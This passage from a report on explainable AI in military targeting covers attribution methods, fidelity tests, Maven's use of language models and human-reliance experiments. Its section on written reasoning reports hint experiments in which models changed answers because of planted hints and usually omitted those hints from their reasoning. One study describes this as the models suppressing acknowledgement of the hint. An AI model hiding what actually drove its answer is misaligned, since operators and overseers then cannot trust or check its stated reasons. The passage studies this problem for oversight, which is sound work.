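where n is the number of inputs, v(S) is the score when only the inputs in the set S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In other words, the software adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the score rises when i arrives.

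Suppose two new models look for the long shape on the truck bed and the second vehicle beside it, and an alert appears if the score exceeds 0.5.

| Cues in the picture | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Long shape only | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Second vehicle only | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In model A, the long shape raises the score by 0.30 when it is added first (from 0.10 to 0.40) and by 0.60 when it is added second (from 0.30 to 0.90). Its share is the average, 0.45. The second vehicle raises the score by 0.20 or 0.50, so its share is 0.35. The two shares add up to 0.80, the full rise from the score with neither cue to the score with both.

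The operator would see a truck with a score of 0.90, of which 0.45 comes from the long shape and 0.35 from the second vehicle. The operator could not tell from these figures that neither cue alone would have produced an alert, and might even conclude that the long shape was enough, because adding its 0.45 to the remaining 0.10 gives 0.55. Model A actually gives a truck with only the long shape a score of 0.40.

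Model B has exactly the same shares, and there the long shape alone does produce an alert. So if the operator zooms in and finds that the "second vehicle" is a shadow, the alert should disappear under model A and stand under model B, but the explanation is identical. The shares leave out the interaction between the cues, which in model A is

0.90 − 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.30

This is what the two cues contribute jointly, beyond what each contributes alone. The Shapley formula splits it equally between them. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) examines how heat maps handle logical relations between inputs. A simple example is a rule that raises an alert only when both cues are present.

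With two cues, the screen could show all four scores. With 20 cues there are more than a million combinations, so software estimates the shares from a sample of them. It also needs a way to represent an absent cue. There is no picture of the same truck without its neighbour, so the software fills the gap with grey, a blur or part of another picture. The choice of fill can change v(S), and therefore the shares.

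### Simple models fitted around one case

A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the network near one case. The best-known method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the picture and runs each through the network. It then fits a weighted sum to the scores, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The operator sees the weights of that sum as a list or as coloured regions. LIME needs only inputs and outputs, so a force could use it on a model whose supplier keeps the design secret. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) cites work that applies LIME to recognising targets in radar images.

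The surrogate's weights depend on which altered copies count as close to the original. If the surrogate fits all four rows of model A equally, its weights are 0.45 and 0.35, the same as the Shapley shares. If the fit leaves out the truck with neither cue as too different from the original, the weights become 0.60 and 0.50. A weighted sum can't represent the interaction between the cues, so the fit to all four rows is only approximate and gives a truck with both cues 0.825 instead of 0.90. The fit to three rows matches those rows exactly but gives a truck with neither cue a meaningless score of −0.20. An operator shown one pair of weights today and the other tomorrow might think the network had changed. LIME also picks its altered copies at random, so even two runs with the same settings can produce different weights.

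### Counterfactuals and stored examples

To produce a counterfactual explanation, the software searches for a small change to the case that would alter the output. For model A, it would find "no alert without the second vehicle" and "no alert without the long shape". The alert therefore requires both features, which the shares do not show. The software can check each counterfactual by running the network on the altered picture.

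The hard part of producing a counterfactual explanation is finding a useful change to the input. The smallest change that alters an image classifier's decision is often a faint pattern spread over many pixels, which a person can't see or learn from. Developers therefore have to restrict the search to changes that an operator would recognise and that could happen, such as a vehicle driving away. Several counterfactuals can also be true at once. If removing either a long shape or a second vehicle from the image would change the decision, an operator told only about the shape may not think to check the vehicle.

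Software can also explain a label by showing similar pictures from the training data. It records the activity of a late layer of the network for every stored picture, does the same for the new one and displays the closest matches with their labels. If every match stands on a concrete pad, the operator is usefully warned that the network may be relying on the pad. But the network may have found the pictures similar because of a texture that the operator doesn't notice, and an operator who sees three launchers will naturally assume that the shape was the reason. The stored labels can be wrong too, particularly if an earlier version of the network produced them and a hurried analyst confirmed them.

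### Readable models and estimates of uncertainty

If people can read a model's calculation, that calculation is the explanation. It is therefore completely faithful to the model, but it covers only what happens after the model receives its inputs. Some engineers are trying such models for target recognition in radar images, where a heat map may help little because most people can't interpret the bright specks underneath it. *EMWaveNet* (2024), for example, bases its network on the physics of how electromagnetic waves travel. An explanation in those terms could suit a radar engineer better than an operator.

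Uncertainty estimates indicate how far to trust an output but don't explain what caused it. One approach is to train several networks from different random starting weights and show how much their outputs differ. However, if the networks learned from the same pictures, they may all make the same mistake, and the estimated uncertainty will then be low even though the output is wrong.

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels. Testers collect labelled pictures that the network did not train on. For each picture, they calculate 1 minus the score of the correct label, which is large when the network gave that label a low score. Suppose they have 99 pictures and want the set to include the correct label 90 per cent of the time. They sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that value is 0.85, the software lists every label that scores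 at least 0.15. The truck that scored 0.81 for "launcher", 0.18 for "truck" and 0.01 for "bus" would then appear as "launcher or truck", which shows the operator which alternative to rule out.

If new pictures come from the same source as the test pictures, the method is mathematically guaranteed to include the correct label in its sets at least 90 per cent of the time on average, however bad the network is. A bad network produces longer sets. The guarantee covers only the average, so if one picture in 20 shows a launcher, the method could leave "launcher" out of the set for every one of those pictures and still meet the target. Testers can prevent this by setting a separate limit for each label, provided they have enough pictures of launchers.

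The guarantee fails under distribution shift, which armed forces should expect. As with ordinary scores, the sets can't include a label the network lacks, and 90 per cent coverage doesn't mean that 90 per cent of launcher alerts are correct.

### Tests of fidelity

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers and making the maps again. A network with random weights has learned nothing about the objects in a picture, so its maps should look different. Some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so those methods were mostly tracing the edges in the picture. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, cites this work as evidence that looking at the maps is not enough to judge them.

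The maps in the sign-language study passed the randomisation check because they became nearly uniform when the researchers randomised the last parts of the network. Passing shows that a map depends on the network, but the map could still point to the wrong cause.

Later tests remove the parts of the picture that a map marks as important. Hooker and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels, retrained the network on the damaged pictures and measured how far accuracy fell. Several methods did about as well as a random ranking. However, retraining creates a different network, which may rely on cues that the original ignored.

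Another test needs less computation and does not change the network. It deletes pixels in order of importance and tracks how quickly the score falls, then restores them in the same order and tracks how quickly it rises. The sign-language study used this test on 200 images to compare Grad-CAM, a variant called Grad-CAM++ and a random control. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, and most operators would probably have preferred these neater maps. The Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of the background. The researchers concluded that these broader maps described the network more accurately, because it gathered evidence from the whole hand.

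According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the results of these tests depend on how large the removed pieces are, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the score of the predicted label or the correct one. *Explainable artificial intelligence: from inherent explainability to large language models* (2025), a survey, reports that some methods score well when testers remove the most important pixels first and badly when they remove the least important first. The results of one popular test also change with the model, the dataset and how long the network has trained. So a supplier's claim that its heat maps are "faithful" means little without the details of the test.

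*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) compared attribution methods on three datasets of satellite scenes, using measures of fidelity, robustness and other qualities. On one measure of robustness, random maps beat every real method in two of the three datasets. This is mostly a fault of the measure, but anyone using it to choose a method for those two datasets would have picked random maps over real methods. The 2025 survey also includes tests on satellite images. In the studies it reviews, two well-known gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and input-times-gradient, often had low fidelity.

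These datasets are for labelling whole scenes, which is a different problem from identifying a truck a few pixels long. Public tests on military images seem to be rare. A force could run deletion tests on its own images with its own model, always including a random control.

Engineers could also test an explanation method by planting a known cause. If they add a small mark to every launcher picture, train a copy of the network on those pictures and confirm that the copy relies on the mark, a good method should highlight it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) takes this general approach, using artificial data for which researchers know the right answer. A method that fails to highlight the mark is not worth showing to operators, but one that succeeds may still miss a subtler cue, such as the angle of the light.

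An enemy could also exploit fragile explanations. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites two studies in which altering a picture in ways people couldn't see changed its heat map.

### What language models do in Maven

Operators may soon receive more explanations as text than as colour-coded images. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the system has more than 100,000 users and already includes language models. CSIS describes tools that let users analyse documents they upload and build assistants that draw on their organisation's information. A former Maven technology chief says that the models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. In a demonstration by Palantir, which builds the system, an analyst receives an alert about unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery and asks a chatbot about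 it, according to NDTV, citing Wired.

Reports differ on how directly language models are involved in choosing targets. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites the Wall Street Journal's report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) describes a more limited role, in which Claude was an interface that coordinated other parts of Maven and did not recommend targets directly. The report notes that some of its account of the system is speculative. GZERO Media (2026) cites the journalist Katrina Manson's finding that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day without language models and 5,000 with them.

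Forecast International also says that Claude did not do Maven's object detection, which separate vision models handle. If an analyst asks the chatbot why the software put a yellow box around a truck, the chatbot has no access to the vision network's calculation unless someone has built a connection to it. Without one, it can repeat the label and the score and describe what launchers generally look like, but its answer is a guess at the reason for the box, even though it may read like the actual reason.

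The models also change. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites a Pentagon official as saying that all the Maven work had moved off Claude months earlier, after a dispute over limits on the model's military use. Maven's users now have versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Findings about the reliability of Claude's explanations may not apply to those models.

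### Written reasoning and what moved the answer

Even when a language model makes a judgement itself, the reasons it writes may not be what caused that judgement. Many models now write out a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanations of itself are doubtful because the model generates them by the same process as its answers and has no separate access to how that process worked.

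Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer by planting a hint. In 2025 Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer, such as a remark about which option an expert favours. When the hint changed the answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length and detail did not indicate fidelity.

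Young repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 12 models he describes as open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. The model switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint, or 29 per cent. A language model used as a judge classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of the cases it assessed. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and larger models were not clearly better.

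| Hint | Cases where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

The two lowest rates are the most relevant to targeting. A file on a suspect may well contain the system's earlier assessment, or a note that a senior officer thinks he is a fighter. If either makes the model more likely to answer "fighter", these results suggest that the written reasoning will often cite something else.

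An operator may see even less than this, because many products show the final answer and hide the reasoning before it. Young searched both for keywords connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning passages and 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young concludes that the models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, but either way the operator doesn't learn about the hint.

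The exact rates are uncertain. A different procedure, which counted any matching keyword as an acknowledgement and sent only unclear cases to judges, gave 82.6 per cent overall instead of 69.7. For the professor hint it gave 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9, presumably because reasoning can mention a professor without acknowledging that the professor determined the answer. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent in Young's study, almost twice Anthropic's figure, and Young thinks his more explicit hints partly explain the difference. He also ran each question without a hint only once, so some answers may have changed by chance. In those cases, reasoning that didn't mention the hint would have been accurate.

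Still, both studies found that models often leave out what influenced their answers. Young cites another experiment, on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained simple detectors on a model's internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the detectors could predict whether it would use a hint, and they were as accurate as another language model that had read the full reasoning. Once the reasoning was complete, the detectors did better. Developers with access to a model's internal activity may therefore detect influences that someone reading its text can't.

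However, a model's explanation of its own answer can contain real information about the model and help someone predict what it will do in the next case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model answered a question, for instance about a patient's risk of heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a related question, with or without the explanation. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and they contained information that an outside observer of the model did not have.

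These findings are compatible, because an explanation can describe a model's general approach well enough to improve predictions and still omit a senior officer's remark that decided this case. The omission may matter more to an operator judging one man on a list.

Better training may help. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to give reasoning that another model can use to predict their answers to altered questions. A force adopting such a model would still need to test it with the kinds of hints found in its own files. The tests would also need to use its analysts' wording, because just asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate, as *From Plausible to Actionable* notes.

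### Why a fluent false reason can be worse than none

Suppose a system labels a vehicle "launcher, 81 per cent" by relying on an old report that launchers were in the area, but the screen reads "The vehicle carries a long cylindrical object consistent with a launch tube." The operator checks the picture, sees a long object and approves the label. The sentence on the screen is true, but the system didn't rely on it, so the operator has not checked the old report, which might be wrong. An operator who saw only the label and percentage would at least know that the reason was missing.

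The false reason also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The operator may count the picture and the report as two sources that agree, even though the software read the picture as it did only because of the report. After an incident, the false reason remains in the file as a plausible justification and may lead an investigator to look for the fault in the wrong place.

One could reasonably reply that the operator needs evidence about the truck, not a history of the software's calculation. If the truck has a launch tube, the label is right whatever produced it. This fits what the law seems to require for a list of suspects, where someone has to verify the evidence about each suspect. A model's written reason can usefully suggest what to check, even if it does not reflect the model's calculation at all.

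But the reply works only if the check could settle the question. A clear close-up of a launch tube might do that, but "a long cylindrical object" could equally describe a load of pipes. When the evidence is ambiguous, the operator has to rely on the system's classification, so it matters what that classification was based on. Fidelity matters even more to developers and investigators, because they have to predict or find the system's mistakes. The operator's screen would be safer with two separate labels, "Features visible in the picture" for what anyone can check and "What changed the score" only for results that the software has tested on the network.

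### What citing sources can and cannot repair

Retrieval-augmented generation can tie a language model's statements to documents. Software searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's instructions, and the model writes an answer with references. This suits intelligence work, where US standards require analysts to make their conclusions traceable to sources. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* is a research question from a US Air Force intelligence unit about how to verify that a language model meets those standards.

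References make invented facts much easier to catch. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* warns that models sometimes fabricate sources. An ordinary program can check that a cited report exists and contains the quoted words, without relying on another model. An analyst can then open the report to check who wrote it, when, and whether it supports the claim. For Christo's score of seven, a link to the original text message would let a linguist check the translation.

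A reference to a document can't show that the document caused the answer. The software can test this to some extent by removing the document and asking again. If the answer changes, the document probably mattered, though the test should be repeated a few times because the models are sensitive to wording. If the answer stays the same, the document may have had no effect, or another document may have been enough on its own. Removing documents one at a time can't distinguish these cases, so the software would have to remove them in combinations, as with the two cues on the truck.

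References also can't show what the search missed. If a report that Christo delivers bread to the barracks uses a different spelling of his name, the answer can cite four real documents accurately and still leave out the one that clears him. A separate search for contrary evidence would help, but it could miss the report for the same reason.

A reference also does not correct errors in the source it points to. During the US strikes on Iran in 2026, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 175 people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) reports that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the building had once belonged to the military base next door. It was fenced off sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's data apparently still treated it as part of the base. Some early reports blamed Claude,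 but Forecast International considers them mistaken.

If a language model had written the case for that target, it could have cited the agency's record correctly, and an analyst who opened the record would have found that it supported the claim. The date the building was last checked would have been more useful, because it would have shown that the information was about ten years old. Someone would still have had to compare the record with a recent picture.

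## What people do with explanations in experiments

Telling the analyst that a record is old helps only if the analyst notices and checks the record. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how people respond to such information, usually by giving volunteers a task, a machine adviser and an explanation. Their conclusions depend a good deal on what they count as success.

### Trust, agreement and appropriate reliance

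Trust is an attitude toward a system, and reliance is what someone does with its output. Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct output and reject incorrect output. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, describes this as distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. According to *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, the test of appropriate reliance is whether it changes with the quality of the recommendation, not whether trust is high.

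Suppose a system produces 100 alerts, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and operators review them with one of three screens.

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alerts accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong alerts accepted (of 20) | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| Agreement with the system | 74 | 90 | 74 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 74 | 90 |

A researcher who measured only agreement would recommend explanation A over explanation B. With A, operators agree with the system much more often and would probably say they trusted it more, but they make no more correct decisions than before. With B, agreement stays at 74 and correct decisions rise to 90.

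Overall accuracy can mislead too. Operators who approved all 100 alerts without looking would make 80 correct decisions, more than operators made without an explanation, but they would also approve all 20 wrong alerts. In targeting, accepting a wrong alert can kill civilians and rejecting a right one can let a launcher escape, so researchers need to report the first two rows separately.

Experiments often don't record what people do with explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that 28 reported more trust, confidence or willingness to use the system, while 11 documented changes in what clinicians did. Even among those 11, the review counts higher acceptance and fewer overrides as good results, and by that standard explanation A would be a success.

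Rejecting good advice can also be deadly. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the Vincennes as an example. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Explaining right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), looked at right and wrong advice separately. In the earlier studies they collected, explanations had made people more accurate, but the AI would have done better on its own. They therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay, judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. Other groups did the same with book reviews or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. Each condition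 had about 100 people.

Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, software highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. No software could produce reasonable explanations for the law questions, so the researchers wrote short arguments based on a textbook and made up arguments for the wrong answers. Someone given a wrong answer to a law question might therefore also have read a well-written argument for it, much like one a language model could now produce.

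Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised people's accuracy on beer reviews from 82 to 89 per cent, above the AI's own 84 per cent. When highlighted words were added as an explanation, accuracy was 88 per cent, which was not significantly different. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which is the pattern of explanation A. Laziness doesn't fully account for this, because the people reading beer reviews earned an extra bonus only if they were more than 90 per cent accurate, which they couldn't achieve by copying the AI.

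Book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got these cases right. Bansal and colleagues think that seeing obvious mistakes may have taught participants to be wary of the AI.

DARPA's programme came to a more favourable conclusion. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA slide deck, reports user studies with 12,700 participants, 10,800 of whom worked unsupervised, for example as crowd workers. People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their performance only if the task was hard enough that they needed help. Turek also states that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases.

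That seems to contradict the results of two of Bansal's three tasks, but it fits the third, which used book reviews. An explanation can expose a mistake if the person knows enough to recognise it, but otherwise it gives them another reason to agree. Turek's slides summarise many different studies without separate figures for right and wrong advice, so I would put more weight on the smaller experiment here.

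Explanations sometimes have no visible effect. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions with an AI adviser. They agreed with it 58.9 per cent of the time without explanations of its fairness and 56.6 per cent with them, which is not a significant difference. The comparison included only 48 people, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also counted agreement whether or not the AI was right.

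### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference.

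It mattered much more who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One of the experiments they discuss used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
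| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In targeting, armed forces most want software for work that people do badly or slowly, such as searching thousands of images, so operators may be least able to correct the system on the tasks where it is most useful.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. This time, though, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

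A gain over people working alone is encouraging, but it isn't evidence of appropriate reliance. If the AI is better than the person, an explanation that persuades people to accept all of its advice will also produce a gain. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory and say it can't establish causes, since studies with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways.

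### Experiments on military decisions

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had a few seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and answer. They then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

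Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI may therefore make people more willing to follow its advice, and only greater knowledge makes them more selective.

Changing an answer was not always a mistake, since some recommendations were right. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing between two options, so they had little to lose by following the recommendations.

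In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues reminded participants that errors could kill children. They then showed eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

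In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy had been 72 per cent before its advice and fell to 54 per cent in those cases. In the second, with 423 people online, participants reversed their identification in 67 per cent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than chance. The robot had told them it could be wrong. When it agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

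People doing the task were left very unsure of what they had seen, had no way to check and never learned who had been right. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedure. The results show how far people may follow a machine when they have nothing else to rely on, but they are a poor estimate of what an analyst with the original images would do.

Trained people seem to do better. Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong on the easier pictures, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and the civilians in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. Other differences are hard to adjust for, since the cadets had chosen a military career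 and took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians.

The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. In both groups, people rejected a correct recommendation in about 45 per cent of all the trials analysed. Some may have distrusted the AI, and others may just have been sure of their own answer.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving weight to testing is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An exaggerated account of a system's testing could therefore mislead trained people more than untrained ones.

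None of these three experiments showed participants an explanation, but a fourth study did. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel, for which researchers built a close replica of a real targeting aid. Its summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion (reluctance to follow the software), especially where an attack would cause high collateral damage. One of the researchers writes for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that these soldiers approved strikes more readily if intelligence officers, not software, had supplied the information.

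This weakens the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the software recommends. Explanations reduced the aversion. Less aversion means more approvals, which is an improvement only if the additional approvals are of correct recommendations. The law can require reluctance to approve a strike that may kill many civilians. A fall in aversion therefore doesn't distinguish explanation A from explanation B in the earlier table.

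In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of machine advice on ethical military decisions, soldiers often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none reported following the advice blindly. Those who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons. They may have decided for those reasons, but people can also find reasons for advice they have already accepted, so such reports can't replace counting how many decisions were right.

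### Why explanations persuade

One likely cause is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which hearing an explanation made people agree even when it was wrong. Holbrook's participants, who were given no explanation of the robot's advice, reversed their decisions more often if they rated it as intelligent. The robot's appearance mattered little, since participants changed 65 per cent of their identifications when a machine that showed only a text box disagreed with them and 68 per cent when a talking humanoid did. An explanation may add to an impression of competence that people already have.

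Checking an AI's reasoning also takes effort. In the responses Bansal and colleagues analysed, 29 people said they used the highlighted words to read faster and 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. People who read only the highlighted words save time but see just the evidence behind the AI's answer. Turek reports that the mental effort of interpreting explanations can reduce people's performance.

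A third cause is that many explanations don't help anyone verify the model's answer. An operator can learn what a model relies on and still not know whether its answer is right. In one DARPA study, radiologists saw example images chosen to explain how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting the patient's condition. That skill is useful to a developer looking for faults, but a doctor needs to know whether the patient's lung has collapsed.

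Explanations work better when they connect with something the person already knows. Bansal and colleagues describe a readable model that had learned to associate a history of asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts could see that this was suspicious. An operator could similarly object to a model that treats a concrete pad as evidence of a launcher, but would find it much harder to object to one that relies on an unnamed pattern of texture and shadow.

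Explanations that users rate more highly don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In an experiment with beer reviews, 53 per cent of participants found explanations written by a person useful and 38 per cent found those from software useful, but participants did not make significantly better decisions with the human-written ones. A force that chose explanations by asking operators which they liked could easily choose ones that don't improve their decisions.

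### Remedies and their costs

Designers can make people think before they see the advice, or show the advice only on request. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance when people planned healthy meals. However, Holbrook's own participants had to commit to an answer first, and still reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed. They could not look at the symbols again once these had disappeared. Deciding first probably helps more when people can return to the evidence, as an analyst can with a stored image. It also takes extra time on every case, including the easy ones.

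Another remedy is to show evidence for and against the AI's advice. Bansal and colleagues tested one version that always showed both and another that added the counter-evidence only when the AI's confidence was low. The second version made people less likely to agree with uncertain advice, as intended, but did not significantly improve accuracy.

The AI got eight of the 50 reviews wrong, and seven of those errors were in the low-confidence half. The AI was right about the other 18 reviews in that half, so counter-evidence gave people seven chances to correct a mistake and 18 chances to reject a right answer. This may explain why counter-evidence didn't help people decide these cases, even though they included most of the AI's errors.

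Participants had to choose one answer or the other, but an operator who has doubts can often ask for another image. A screen that leads to 18 unnecessary checks and seven necessary ones may therefore still be worth using in targeting, if wrongly approving a strike is much worse than delaying a correct one. The checks take analysts' time, though, and the target may move away in the meantime.

Information about the situation itself may help more than information about the model. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), contextual information was more effective at reducing overreliance and showing people the AI's limits. Participants who had it performed significantly better than those with no insight into the system, but took longer. This fits the idea that people need a way to verify the AI's answer. For a targeting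 system, providing context would mean showing operators a second image or the record of who uses a building, alongside or instead of a heat map.

Timing also matters. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), clinicians marked brief disturbances in sleep recordings. Their results were most reliable when they used AI with explanations afterwards, as a quality check, and this again took more time. But the researchers used the same standard to train the AI and to score the clinicians. Clinicians who followed the AI more closely would tend to match that standard better, so the benefit may be smaller against an independent one.

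Telling people why a system makes mistakes can lead them to rely on it more. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review, describes an experiment in which participants who saw an aid make errors stopped trusting even reliable aids, but relied on the aid more if they learned why it might err. This helps when the aid is reliable, but a good explanation of a poor aid's failures could restore trust that the aid doesn't deserve.

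Puscas's preference for real-time information over explanations after the event has some experimental support. Schraagen cites a review of 17 experiments in which this kind of transparency tended to improve people's awareness of the situation and their performance without adding to their mental workload. In his own study of an automated car, transparency alone gave people a better understanding of the situation than either explanations alone or the two combined. But an automated car takes visible actions that can be forecast, unlike a list of suspects.

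### From volunteers to trained crews

Most of these experiments used people with no training in the task and no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no such bias in four. Five of the nine used crowd workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their real jobs. Crowd workers want to finish quickly, and the survey suggests that many of them had no reason to check.

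The West Point and Israeli results fit this pattern. Holbrook's and Bansal's reversal rates are not reliable predictions for an experienced targeting cell, because crews know their equipment, can learn from one another's mistakes, and face consequences that a small online payment can't reproduce.

In other ways, operators may be more likely than the participants in these experiments to accept wrong advice. The machine's advice in the experiments was often wrong, in 16 per cent of Bansal's reviews and at random in the aircraft task. Kahn and colleagues cite a literature review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has checked 200 alerts and found them all correct has little reason to check the next one carefully. Bansal's participants also learned after every answer whether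 they had been right, whereas an operator may find out weeks after a strike or never.

Expertise probably helps most when the operator can see the answer. Like someone reading a book review, an experienced analyst looking at a clear picture of a truck can use an explanation to catch a mistake. According to the survey, most studies that found automation bias involved predictions about the future, which are harder to judge. A score for how likely a man is to belong to an armed group is closer to those predictions, because a picture of him can't show whether he belongs. Training may make an analyst more careful with such a score, but the analyst will still lack the evidence needed to check it.

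## Explanations under time pressure

Even an analyst who has all the evidence needs time to check it. The full alert about the missile launcher had eight lines, and several of them required more work, such as getting a new image or ordering a check for civilians. How much of that work anyone does depends on how many other alerts are waiting.

### A time budget

The average time available for each case is

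seconds per case = 3,600 × number of reviewers / cases per hour

Two reviewers who receive 120 cases an hour have 60 seconds for each. If a proper check covers five items of evidence at 15 seconds each, they need 75 seconds. Something has to give way:

| What gives way | What the reviewers do |
|---|---|
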